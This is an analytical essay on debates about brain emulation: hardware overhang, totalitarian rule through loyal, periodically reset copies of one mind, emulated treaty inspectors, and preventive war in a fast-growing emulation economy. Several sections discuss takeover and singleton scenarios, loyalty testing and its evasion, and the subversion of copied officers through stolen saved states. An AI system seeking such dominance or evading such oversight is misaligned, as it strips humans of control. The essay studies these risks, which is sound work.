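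Hanson thought the leading group might make many trillions of dollars more than its rivals, and that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. He did not think the leader could "take over the world" unless it had a strong world government or a powerful cartel behind it, but Shulman thought it could. In Shulman's scenario, a state with a large share of the world's computers runs its emulations at a thousand or a million times human speed, becomes secure against revolt at home and extends its control to the rest of the planet.

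Britain's example supports Hanson only if the first group to run emulations faces similar limits. British factories took decades to change the world economy, and foreigners had time to visit them, hire their mechanics and build their own. Emulations running a thousand times as fast as a human would do almost three years of thinking each day. The group would still have to wait for ships, concrete and chip factories, so the power it gained in a year would depend on how much it could do by thinking alone.

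### Which technology arrives last

The three posts assume very different amounts of hardware. Miller's first emulation runs on billions of dollars' worth of machines and thinks at a tenth of human speed, while Shulman's project has millions of copies almost immediately. Either could happen, depending on which required technology arrives last.

Suppose scientists can already scan a brain and model its cells, but computers are too slow to run the model. Several groups wait for better hardware, and each tries as soon as the largest available computer can run one emulation. The first to succeed has a single emulation that works more slowly than a human, so a rival that takes another year falls behind by less than a year of one person's work.

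If computers are cheap and plentiful but nobody knows how to model the cells, the first group to solve this can immediately run thousands of copies. The computing power already in place when emulation first works is called a hardware overhang. Each year of lead then gives the group thousands of worker-years. It could also run fewer copies at higher speed. If it ran a hundred copies at a hundred times human speed, each copy would gain a century of experience during a one-year lead over a rival.

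The computing power needed depends heavily on how much detail a working emulation requires. Published estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second), according to AI Impacts (2015). Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOPS for the three levels of detail that the specialists at the 2007 workshop found most plausible.

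They found that computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. On the slower trend, a billion dollars would buy 10^22 FLOPS in about 2049. The table shows what a computer bought with that budget could run then and five years later.

| Detail the emulation needs | FLOPS per copy | 2049 | 2054, slower trend | 2054, if prices fall at the faster rate |
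|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks of firing nerve cells | 10^18 | 10,000 copies | 60,000 copies | 220,000 copies |
| Electrical behaviour within each cell | 10^22 | 1 copy | 6 copies | 22 copies |
| Chemistry within each cell | 10^25 | 1 copy at 1/1,000 of human speed | 1 copy at 1/165 speed | 1 copy at 1/45 speed |

If an emulation has to simulate the brain's chemistry, the group's single emulation in 2049 would take almost three years to do one day's work. If simulating networks of firing cells is enough, the same money would run enough emulations to match the workforce of a small town.

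The roadmap's dates for supercomputers look too early. It gives 2019 as the year when a million dollars would buy 10^18 FLOPS at supercomputer prices, but its price formula gives about 2026. The table seems to start from Roadrunner, a 2008 machine that reached 10^15 FLOPS, as if it had cost a million dollars, though the roadmap elsewhere puts the machine's price at about 100 million. The dates for ordinary computers, which the example uses, match their formula.

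The level of detail affects the number of copies more than five years of falling hardware prices. Going from the second row to the first multiplies the number of copies by 10,000, as much as 15 to 26 years of falling prices would. If a group built its first emulation with a full electrical model of each cell, then discovered that a much simpler model worked just as well, it could go from one copy to 10,000 on the same hardware. Hanson expected savings of this kind, and they could give one group a sudden jump even where computing power arrived last.

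If computing power is the bottleneck, people would see emulations of smaller brains years before a human one. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a mouse emulation would become affordable 11 to 19 years before a human one at the same level of detail, and a macaque emulation three to five years before. If cell models arrive last, the hardware for a human brain will already exist when the first mouse emulation runs, and people will have only as much warning as it takes to scan a human brain and adapt the models.

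An overhang gives one group a decisive advantage only if that group also keeps others from using the method. Rivals own computers too, and if the group publishes its cell models, hundreds of laboratories can run copies in the same month. The change would then be sudden, but no single group would control it.

The idle computers may also be less useful than the raw totals suggest. Updating a brain model requires constantly fetching data from memory, and the roadmap found that while memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, access times took almost 19 years to improve as much. It also warned that consumer computers might develop in ways that suit emulation poorly, for instance by trading processing power for lower energy use. If a group had to order special chips instead, its rivals would have time to find out about the project.

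Sandberg and Bostrom left open which technology would come last. They thought computing power and money for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back, but they also called working out how cells behave from images the hardest and least understood part of the task. If that problem remains unsolved for decades while computers improve, the result is an overhang.

### The case for emulating sooner, and the replies

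Hanson had already advised researchers in 1994 to help speed up emulation technology. He argued that computers would keep improving even if politicians held up emulation research, so a delayed transition would be more sudden and more likely to cause military and social upheaval. By contrast, he thought molecular manufacturing would probably arrive less suddenly after a delay, because ordinary factories would have narrowed the gap in the meantime.

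In 2009, Hanson applied the argument to the order in which the technologies arrive. He considered it most dangerous for cell models to come last, because progress in cell modelling is hard to forecast and a breakthrough could surprise everyone except the group that made it.

Shulman and Sandberg extended the reasoning to AI in general in 2010. They argued that people who believe human-level software is very hard to write should expect a later but sharper change, since hardware would keep improving while programmers struggled. Such people often conclude instead that there is little to worry about. Slowing hardware progress could prevent the sharper change, but few people want slower computers, and it is hard to keep up defences for decades against a breakthrough that may never come. Getting emulation to work while computers are still barely good enough looks more practical.

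Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, and Sandberg reached a similar conclusion in 2013. They thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because processors would still be slower and its effects more gradual. They were less sure that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them would help by letting more people be among the first emulations. Their conclusions depended on whether owners could protect their computers from theft.

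These arguments support speeding up only some of the research. If cell models arrive last, more money for scanning won't produce the first emulation any sooner, and may just mean that more brains have been scanned by the time the models are ready. To shrink the overhang, funders would have to speed up the cell models. A twenty-year delay in those models would multiply the number of copies a fixed budget can run by more than 1,300 on the slower price trend, and by about 250,000 on the faster one.

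But other AI developers could also use cell models. An engineer who learns how nerve cells store memories or recognise faces can build that into a machine that isn't a copy of anyone. The roadmap counted this as a benefit, and listed pattern recognition and AI among the uses for partial results. Someone who worries about AI would see it as a danger, because such a machine might arrive before any emulation does, and it would have neither a particular person's values nor a design that anybody fully understood. The research that best prevents an overhang may therefore also do the most to speed up the development of such a machine. Better scanning reveals less about how brains work, but it shrinks the overhang only if scanning is what holds emulation back.

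The other reply is that delay gives institutions time. Legislatures could decide who owns a copy, and governments could negotiate inspections of each other's server farms. In 2008, Shulman preferred treaties backed by inspection to trusting whoever was ahead. Twenty years is long enough to write a treaty, but governments may not start until they see an emulation. After a long delay, they would have to write the treaty while the first group was running thousands of copies. Governments could learn what to regulate from an early, slow emulation while it could still do little harm.

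How much a delay matters also depends on whether computers keep getting cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a 2004 study in which DeBenedictis expected heat to become the main obstacle for very large machines, though not for another ten to twenty years, and they thought new kinds of hardware could replace the old. If prices stopped falling, waiting another decade would no longer increase what a fixed budget can run, and the argument for hurrying would be much weaker.

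## 2008–2011: Rule by many loyal copies of one mind

A group might also gain control without a technical lead if it found one loyal person and filled every post in its army, police and ministries with copies of that person.

The argument builds on Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) that does not mention emulation. Caplan asked why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century fell and whether a future one could last indefinitely.

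### Why totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan calls governments "totalitarian" if they use terror to try to transform how people think and behave. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long.

Military defeat ended Nazi Germany. Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad, because he faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator and his generals wanted a more cautious foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes softened because of their successors. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping effectively privatized Chinese farming. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years. It appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms grew beyond his control, and the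 Soviet Union dissolved six years later.

Caplan points out that Communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good. This counts against the common Western belief that these systems changed because they worked so badly. In his view, new leaders became unwilling to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain the system. They lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and senior party members saw more of those countries than anyone else did. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and eventually falls so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

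The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admits. There were only a few such regimes, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation.

He then asked which technologies could help a regime overcome these difficulties. Better surveillance of the public would help less than readers of Orwell might expect, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet public afraid after Stalin. The danger comes from party members who hide their doubts until they reach the top. Brain scans might expose them, and genetic tests might keep people prone to critical thinking out of the party. New drugs might make officials docile without making them much less productive. Life extension would keep the first dictator in office, so succession would rarely be an issue. A world government would leave no outside society to compare it with.

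Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges in the next thousand years, and then lasts a thousand more, at 5%. He would raise this to 25% if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1% if the number did not fall. These figures suggest that he gave a single world state at most about a one-in-five chance. If genetic screening for personality became cheap and accurate, his 5% would rise to 10% under extensive government regulation but fall to 3% if parents stayed free to decide. He called the exercise guesswork. After finishing the book, he wrote on Econlib that nuclear war was the only danger in it that gave him pause. This is compatible with his 5% estimate, because a 5% risk spread over a thousand years is small for anyone now alive.

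### Copying a worker at her best

Each of Caplan's technologies would remove one or two causes of collapse. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) described a technology that could remove several at once, though its argument started from productivity rather than politics. Shulman had presented the argument in Oxford that January, in the seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, where he applied it to any intelligent software that people can copy.

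Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He compares such groups to insect colonies and the cells of a body. The members don't have to hold any particular philosophy, as long as they accept deletion when the group's aims require it.

This readiness lets a firm have all its work done by people at their best. The emulated lawyer from Hanson's example might work eight hours a day and read ten contracts. Her hardware runs all 24 hours, because she also eats, rests and sleeps in simulation. At 5 dollars an hour, each contract costs 12 dollars. But in the first hour of a good morning, she can read two contracts. The firm saves her state just before such an hour, then starts a new copy from that state every hour. It gives each copy six minutes of instructions, collects her work at the end of the hour and deletes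 her. Each copy reads 1.8 contracts in the remaining 54 minutes, so the same hardware gets through 43 a day at less than 3 dollars each.

These numbers are illustrative. Shulman gave none, and wrote that the method might multiply productivity "severalfold" for tasks that take less than about an hour. Most of the gain here comes from not using the hardware for sleep and leisure, which triples the working hours. Running the lawyer only while she is fresh in the morning adds 60%, and the time spent on instructions reduces output by a tenth. If each copy needed 48 minutes to learn about the client, the hardware would produce fewer than ten contracts a day, and the firm would do better to let her sleep. For longer jobs, Shulman suggested saving the worker again after she has learned what the job requires and starting copies from that newer state. A merger with 10,000 contracts would then take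 about 5,600 copies, each of whom exists for an hour.

Shulman thought experiments in training might bring even larger gains. A clan could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, keep the best as the starting point for the next round and delete the rest. Because the copies start identical, differences in their results come from the teaching or from chance. No human school can run an experiment this well controlled. The clan could also alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive.

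Suppose each round costs 500,000 dollars, enough to run 1,000 copies for 100 hours each, and makes the best copy 3% more productive. Twenty rounds would cost 10 million dollars and make the best copy 80% more productive. A million working copies could pay that back at 10 dollars each. The more a method depends on the quirks of one mind, the less it helps anyone else, so a large clan would gain a growing advantage over people who exist in only one copy.

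Hanson replied in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He thought that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of these gains more easily than devotion to a group could. An emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. The lawyer, for example, would agree that a copy starts with an hour of paid computing time and ends when that time runs out. Hanson compared this to farmers, who long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough. He expected some selection for emulations who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would need.

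Hanson seems to be right about a law firm. At the end of the hour, the owner of the hardware only has to stop the program, and a court can settle any dispute about the terms. But the contract works because somebody outside the firm enforces it, and a ruler whose own police break their contracts has no other police to enforce them.

### One officer in every post

Shulman suggested using the same methods to produce workers with trusted motives. A government would choose a promising officer, save her state and run copies of her through psychological tests and staged situations. Testers might offer one copy a bribe, order another to shoot and invite a third to join a coup. Technicians would also watch each copy's software as she decided what to do. Every copy made from the saved state starts with the motives, loyalties and dispositions that the tests revealed, so the government could staff an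 army, a police force and a bureaucracy with these copies.

Copies would change with experience, as ordinary officers do when they make friends, hear complaints and see things they didn't expect. Shulman proposes resetting each copy after a short period of work. An officer who began to sympathise with the people she was watching would soon be replaced by a copy with the original's opinions.

A government could copy an officer's saved state billions of times and assign one copy to every resident. For a country of 50 million people, watching everyone around the clock would cost about 2.2 trillion dollars a year at 5 dollars an hour per resident. At 10 cents an hour, it would cost about 44 billion dollars, which many governments could afford.

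Reliable copies would also deal with most of the causes of collapse that Caplan identified. Each new chief of police would be a copy of the same person, at the same age and with the same convictions, so no reformer could rise through the ranks. The regime could keep up with foreign technology without its officials losing faith in it. It could send a copy to study a foreign factory, have her write a report and reset her before the workers' prosperity made her doubt the regime. Copies would not protect a regime from defeat by a stronger enemy, although Shulman thought they would make it more willing to accept enormous casualties.

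Hanson doubted that values are so easy to keep uniform. He suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that one can install in any number of places with almost no effort. Hanson observed that in both organisms and organisations, loyalty and shared values are strongest on a small scale. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a family do, and a team agrees more than a nation does. Parts that adapt to different circumstances may come to value different things, and finding and correcting those differences could take considerable effort. He added that evolution and culture have long favoured loyalty to one's team, so making a mind even more loyal would probably weaken it in some other way, perhaps by reducing its mental agility.

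The comparison with firms and nations is weaker than it looks, because their members were never the same person. Copies start out identical, and a government that resets them every evening doesn't have to look for differences that have built up over years. But resets also have a drawback, which Hanson explains best in the same post.

Even perfect copies may lack a common aim. A commenter on Hanson's post noted that emulations who all put the individual first would gain little of a superorganism's advantage, however much they agreed. If the original most wants to stay alive, each copy will most want its own survival. An ambitious ruler would therefore need to staff his palace guard with copies of a devoted follower rather than copies of himself.

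### Why a copy might accept deletion

Firms and governments would need people who accept deletion. Shulman thought some people alive today already have suitable views. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, rather than being the same person. In his best-known example, a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. In a 2009 PhilPapers survey, more than a third of the philosophers said or leaned towards saying that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer said that the traveller dies.

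The survey covers only part of what an emulated officer would have to accept. Parfit's traveller has a successor who remembers everything up to the moment of departure, but after a reset nobody remembers the deleted officer's day, because the next officer is copied from the same original rather than from her. Shulman acknowledges this gap and says only that the survey suggests some willingness to take a broad view of survival.

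Devotion could lead even someone who regards deletion as death to accept it. Shulman suggested that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her projects and commitments. Someone who cares only about the total amount of good in the world might agree to be deleted to make room for an emulation who would do more good. Shulman expected the best candidates to combine useful skills with some mixture of such values and beliefs.

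Training could then strengthen the attitude, and Shulman argued that even a fairly selfish person would want it to. Suppose Anna cares only about herself and her future copies. She plans to make two, Beth and Clara, and cares about them equally. If Beth cares only about herself, she may take something worth $5 to her even though it costs Clara $20. Anna loses by that, since both are her future. So before she copies herself, she has a reason to change her attitudes so that Beth and Clara will care about each other as much as about themselves.

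This gives Anna a motive but no method, since nobody knows whether training can make a person care about her copies without changing much else about her. The original might also agree to terms that a copy regrets in the last minute of her hour. If the owner deletes that copy anyway, she is a coerced worker rather than a member of a superorganism.

### Competition between firms and between states

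Even if only a few people were willing to accept harsh terms or deletion, their copies would become common if competition favoured them. Hanson's wage model already implied that copies who accept harsher terms would spread, and Shulman added that groups who accept deletion would also do more work on the same hardware.

In the contract example, an ordinary emulation reads ten contracts a day on hardware that costs 120 dollars. If fees fall to 5 dollars a contract, she earns 50 dollars and cannot pay for the hardware she runs on. A clan that uses hourly copies earns about 216 dollars on the same hardware. It will rent more machines as long as they cost less than that, which drives up the rent for everyone else. Shulman thought that even a modest advantage could price self-concerned emulations out of a market this competitive.

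Superorganisms might also find it easier to profit from research. A clan that spends 10 million dollars on better training could not recover the money if the improved copies undercut one another. Patents and copyrights could limit this, but Shulman expected huge temptations to piracy, because emulated labour would make up a far larger share of a firm's costs than any software does today. Members of a superorganism would avoid undercutting one another without legal enforcement, since they would share its interest in keeping the price up.

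A legislature could forbid such practices, but Shulman thought competition between states would undermine the law. He assumed that an emulation economy might double in size within weeks. Suppose two countries start with equally large economies. If the economy of the country that permits hourly copies doubles every four weeks, and that of the country that bans them doubles every eight, the first will be eight times as large as the second after 24 weeks. The second country may drop its ban or end up taking orders from the first.

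Shulman's argument depends on how fast the economy grows. Hanson's growth model gave a doubling time of 18 months. If one economy doubled in 18 months and the other in 36, the gap after 24 weeks would be about 11%, and the legislators would have years to negotiate a common rule. The argument is strong if growth is extremely fast, but much less urgent if power stations and chip factories take as long to build as they do now.

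Hanson accepted that a clan of intensively trained copies would coordinate somewhat better than a group of strangers, and he expected all the workers in some trades to be copies of one well-trained emulation. But he thought this would make organisations somewhat larger, not lead one of them to cover the world. Shared values do not guarantee good coordination, and organisations can coordinate people who do not share values. He also pointed out that emulations would need property rights to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them. Once such a system existed, extending it to dealings within a clan would be easy.

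### A permanent tyranny or an enforceable treaty

A police force of tested copies of one emulation would enforce whatever that emulation was loyal to when its state was saved. Shulman noted that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution, stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, or impose "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He cited Caplan's chapter for this last danger.

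In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that a singleton's powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its supremacy and controlling the major features of its domain. Loyal copies would help most against internal threats, such as mutinies and palace coups, which rulers have found hard to eliminate. In his 2008 chapter, Caplan doubted that one country could take over the world through a technical breakthrough, because modern communications would soon spread it to others. He expected any world government to begin democratically and perhaps decay later. Copied officials would matter in that case too, because a tyrant who came to power in such a government could use them to make sure nobody reversed the change.

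Shulman also concludes that copies could help states that distrust each other keep agreements. Suppose two countries, Norland and Sudland, agree not to develop a certain weapon, and each wants to inspect the other's laboratories. Norland won't admit a human inspector from Sudland, because the inspector would go home knowing the layout of the building, the state of Norland's other research and the best places to bomb.

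Shulman proposed joint teams of emulated inspectors, with copies from each country's ruling clan. Each team would run inside a program that protects the inspectors from tampering and whose code everyone can read. All the inspectors could check the camera feeds. They could send only short, public messages, so that nobody could hide a code in them, but each inspector would have her own way to alert the outside world to a violation. Technicians would regularly return the team to its saved states, which would erase the inspected country's other secrets from the inspectors' memories. The only information to leave the building would be whether they had found a weapon.

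The parties could build up a singleton by agreement by adding more countries and more subjects for inspection. Hanson's objection that values are hard to share on a large scale has less force here, because the inspectors don't need to share values with each other. Each remains loyal to her own side and reports the other side's violations.

The scheme has practical weaknesses that Shulman did not discuss. Publishing a program's code does not prove which program a computer in Norland is running, and engineers there could show the team camera footage of an empty building. If Norland hosts the hardware, it might also copy Sudland's inspector and secretly question the copy. The two countries could run the team on neutral ground and send in cameras they had built together, but they would then have to trust whoever guarded the computers and the cables.

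Shulman wanted such elaborate arrangements because he feared what competition could do to emulations. If every small gain in productivity lets a clan expand enormously, and every lag threatens it with bankruptcy, clans will take risks with their own minds. If one clan adopts an alteration that makes workers faster but sometimes drives them insane or changes what they care about, the others must follow or fail. After many such rounds, earlier generations might find nothing of value in the remaining emulations. Shulman feared something similar in space, where competing colonists could spend almost everything within reach on travelling faster than the others.

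Emulations who foresaw this would probably try to create a singleton before they spread too far apart to do so. Shulman therefore thought that superorganisms reduce the risk of endless competition but increase the risk of a singleton with bad values. He advised people to choose and test the first emulations carefully and to encourage benevolence in them, since their characters might shape everything that followed. This is sensible advice, but the choice would belong to whoever builds the first emulation, who might be a general who wants obedience.

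### How rule by copies could fail

Copies of one mind share its flaws, a problem that neither Shulman nor Hanson considers in their exchange. It affects the army and the police more than any other part of the scheme. Suppose 10,000 different officers each have a 1% chance of accepting a certain bribe. About 100 will take it, and the other 9,900 can arrest them. If all 10,000 are copies of one officer in the same situation, there is a 99% chance that nobody takes the bribe and a 1% chance that nearly everybody does. The average number of traitors is the same, but the government of copies may have no loyal officers left to make the arrests.

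Testing should reduce that 1%, but a rival that stole the saved state could run tests too. It could try a million speeches, threats and offers on copies of the officer until one turned her, then broadcast that one to the whole army. Resets would not help, because every fresh copy would be just as easy to persuade. A ruler could protect himself by having several unrelated clans watch each other, but then he would again depend on different people with different loyalties.

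The officer would also know that the government tests people like her. If it has staged a thousand coups and there has never been a real one, any coup she hears about is almost certainly staged, so she has good reason to report it whatever she thinks of the government. A perfect test record may therefore reflect caution as much as loyalty. Her caution would protect the ruler only as long as she couldn't tell a real coup from a staged one. Technicians could check her loyalty if they could read her motives directly from her software, but people could build a working emulation without understanding how it represents motives.

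Caplan thought that totalitarian governments failed to see disasters coming because people were afraid to report bad news. He gave the example of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Officials who don't fear deletion might speak more freely, but if they all came from one saved state, they would tend to overlook the same things.

Hanson objected that using short-lived copies of one central emulation would greatly reduce innovation. Copies in different jobs adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The version that does best on average across all jobs may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

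A detective who is reset every day can read yesterday's notes, but she won't recognise the witness who lied to her or remember which informant needs gentle handling. If the government lets her work for a year without a reset, she becomes a much better detective, but she also has a year in which to change her mind about the government. Shulman's method of saving a worker again after she has learned something would preserve her skill, but the newer state is a slightly different person, so the government has to test her loyalty again. With 5,000 kinds of job and one new saved state a year for each, it would have to approve 5,000 of them a year. Each approval is a small version of the succession problem Caplan described, because the regime must decide whether to trust a changed person with power.

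A ruler could accept worse detectives in exchange for safer ones. Caplan observed that a world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, so a global tyranny might manage with officers who never learn. A country with rivals could not do this for long without falling behind. Resets are therefore more useful to a regime that has already won than to a group still trying to get ahead.

Power would also pass to whoever holds the saved states. Hanson mentions theft and enslavement only as reasons for property rights, and Shulman mentions protection against tampering only for his treaty inspectors, so neither examines what control of the saved states would mean for a government. A technician who can replace the file that the police are started from each morning could change the whole force overnight, while an ordinary plotter has to win over officers one at a time, and any of them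 may betray him.

The ruler could have copies guard the archive too, but they would know only what someone told them about events since their state was saved. An officer whose state dates from last spring needs a briefing each morning on who is in office, which laws have changed and who the enemy is. If she is loyal to the lawful president, a plotter can win her support without changing her values, by telling her that the president died in the summer and that he himself is the lawful successor. She will then defend him as faithfully as she would have defended the president.

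## 2009–2016: When rivals would attack first

A ruler with an army of loyal copies may have little to fear from his own officers, but foreign governments would see how quickly he could enlarge that army. They would have to decide whether to attack him while they could still win.

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examines how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons as a problem of arms control. It starts from a common prediction that software at least as capable as skilled humans, whether written from scratch or copied from human brains, would design its own successors so quickly that biological humans would have little time to deliberate or supervise the work. Several writers wanted laws to slow the research. Others replied that competition between countries would defeat such laws, and some pointed to the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

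A treaty can prevent a war only if it removes the reason for fighting. Political scientists had already explained why a country might attack a rival that is growing stronger, though not with emulations in mind.

### Why a rising power can't buy peace

Suppose Norland, the stronger of two countries, learns that Sudland has begun to run emulated soldiers. An attack by Norland would be preventive if it struck because it expected Sudland to be unbeatable by next year, and pre-emptive if it struck because Sudland was already fuelling its missiles.

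The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that fear of a rival's growth does not fully explain a preventive attack. War destroys people and property, so both sides would do better to agree on the likely outcome without fighting. Sudland doesn't want a war while it is weak, so it could offer Norland money or territory not to attack. Fearon asked what stops rivals from making such a deal.

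His answer is that nobody can make Sudland keep its word. As Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both countries would prefer a guarantee of good behaviour to a costly war, but they know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising country is dominant. Fearon therefore attributed preventive wars to this commitment problem rather than to unequal growth itself. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) added that the problem leads to war when the shift in power is large and rapid.

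A two-period model is enough to explain why. Suppose the countries dispute a gas field that yields 1 unit of revenue in each period. Norland would win a war now with probability p, and a war in the second period with probability q. A war costs Norland c, and the winner keeps the field for good. Attacking now is therefore worth 2p − c to Norland.

If Norland waits, the most that Sudland can give it in the first period is the whole revenue, which is 1. By the second period Sudland is strong, and will give Norland only as much as Norland could get by fighting then. That is q − c, or nothing if a war would cost Norland more than it could expect to win. So Norland attacks if

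2p − c > 1 + max(0, q − c)

If p is 0.8, q is 0.1 and c is 0.2, attacking is worth 1.4 to Norland, while waiting is worth at most 1.0. Sudland could prevent the war by also giving Norland a little over 0.4 of the second period's revenue, and it would be willing to promise this because a war would leave it with less. But when the payment comes due, Norland will be too weak to fight for it, so Sudland will have no reason to pay.

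If war costs Norland 0.7, attacking is worth only 0.9, and Sudland can prevent an attack by handing over nine-tenths of the first period's revenue. Peace is also possible at the lower cost of war if power shifts less. If Norland's chance of winning falls only from 0.8 to 0.7, Sudland must still offer it 0.5 in the second period. Waiting is then worth up to 1.5, more than the 1.4 from attacking.

Powell found the same mechanism in disputes over things that change the balance of power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. In a world with emulations, conceding a chip factory would shift the balance in this way, because the side that got it could run more copies and demand more next time.

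### Growth in weeks

Emulation could cut a country's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.1 within months. Suppose each country's chance of winning equals its share of their combined economies. Norland's economy starts four times as large as Sudland's, so its chance is 0.8. If Norland's economy stands still while Sudland's doubles five times, Norland's chance drops to 0.11. Five doublings take about 50 years at 7% annual growth, seven and a half years with Hanson's doubling time of 18 months, and 20 weeks with a doubling time of four weeks, which is in line with Shulman's "perhaps weeks".

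Over 50 years, the two governments can revise their agreement many times, and Norland loses only a little strength between revisions, but 20 weeks may be too short to negotiate even the first agreement.

Norland's leaders would also think more slowly than Sudland's emulations. If Sudland's negotiators run at a thousand times human speed and Norland gives them 48 hours to answer an ultimatum, they have the equivalent of about five and a half years to prepare their reply. Norland's ministers may then have to judge it in an afternoon. If Norland's leaders expect to be too slow in a crisis, they might authorise commanders or computers to strike if certain warning signs appear, which would make an accidental war more likely. Fast negotiators might find a better bargain, but they can't make Sudland's future government honour it.

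Powell also wrote that a country may attack because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. If Sudland's army doubles every four weeks, Norland must double its own as often to keep the balance, and after 20 weeks it is paying for 32 times as many soldiers.

Shulman later wrote an extended abstract about arms races with the researcher Stuart Armstrong, published on the blog of the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. They argued that military uses of AI such as drones do not greatly upset the balance between leading powers, because a country that lags slightly can defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They were more worried about AI that speeds up the invention of new weapons. A country trailing by only a few months might then be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to safely disarm even a nuclear-armed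 rival. They were writing about AI in general, but emulated weapons engineers could have the same effect.

Gaps of months or years between rival programmes have happened before. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. If an economy doubles every 18 months, a four-year lead makes it more than six times as large as its rival. If it doubles every four weeks, a four-month lead makes it about 20 times as large.

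The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly. Shulman and Armstrong thought that a leader in AI could secure a monopoly with far fewer resources and deaths than the United States would have needed to keep its own. The American case is still a reason not to treat preventive war as inevitable, since a government with a temporary advantage may decide that keeping it isn't worth the resources and lives a war would take.

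### The fear of exclusion

In the two-period model, a country whose chance of winning, p, is at most one half never attacks, because 2p − c can't exceed 1. Such a country might attack if the second period is much longer than the first.

Suppose it lasts nine times as long, so that the whole stake is 10. Norland has a 0.3 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.05 chance later, and war costs it 0.7. Attacking now is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7, or 2.3. Waiting is worth at most 1, because a later war would cost Norland more than it could expect to win. Norland therefore attacks, although it will probably lose.

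A government that feels weak may therefore be more dangerous if it believes its rival's lead will be permanent. If Norland expected to have its own emulations in two years and recover, it would have much less reason to risk an attack. Shulman and Armstrong warned that a national monopoly could become permanently entrenched, and named permanent totalitarianism as one possible result. A rival that believed this would weigh war against the loss of its entire future.

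Sudland can't calm this fear by promising to share its wealth later, for the same reason it can't promise to share the gas revenue. It could instead hand over its brain scans and cell models now. Norland would then grow too and wouldn't have to rely on Sudland's goodwill, but Sudland would lose the lead that made the scans and models so valuable.

The prospect of heavy enough losses can still deter a desperate country. In this example, Norland stays at peace if war costs it 2 or more, twice what the gas field yields in the first period. Nuclear retaliation would harm most countries far more than a gas field would benefit them, though a government might think permanent subjection at least as bad.

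### Suspicion and inspection

The model so far assumes that Norland knows how strong Sudland will become. If Sudland keeps its project so secret that nobody suspects it, nobody will attack it, but partial secrecy is more dangerous.

Suppose Norland suspects that Sudland has an emulation project. Norland's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.8 to 0.1 if the project exists and stay at 0.8 if it doesn't. With a war cost of 0.2, Norland can expect 0.6 in the second period if there is no project and nothing if there is. Attacking now is worth 1.4 over both periods. Once Norland considers the project more than one-third likely, no offer Sudland can make will prevent an attack, even if there is no project.

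Sudland would deny having one whether or not it did, so Norland learns nothing from the denial. Fearon treats this as a separate cause of war. Leaders know more about their own strength than other governments do, and they may get a better deal by misrepresenting it.

Inspectors could find out whether Sudland has an emulation project, but their report might start the war. Powell notes that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. That growing certainty made war more likely. If inspectors found a few hundred emulated engineers in Sudland, doubt would no longer restrain Norland. The two countries would need to agree in advance what happens to a project that inspectors discover.

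Shulman and Armstrong expected verification to be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb programme needs rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers throughout each country. Governments can punish a nuclear violation after they discover it, but a country that secretly succeeded with AI might become strong enough to withstand any punishment. An emulation project might be easier to find in its early years, because it needs a large facility to scan a brain, but once it has a good scan it also needs only people and computers.

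Shulman and Armstrong also thought countries would gain more from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, because a race could end in a disaster for everyone. More computing power lets an AI work faster or in more copies, but people can then no longer supervise its work in detail. The country least worried about this may get ahead. In their model of the race, the risk of disaster depends partly on how many countries compete and how much speed they can gain by taking risks.

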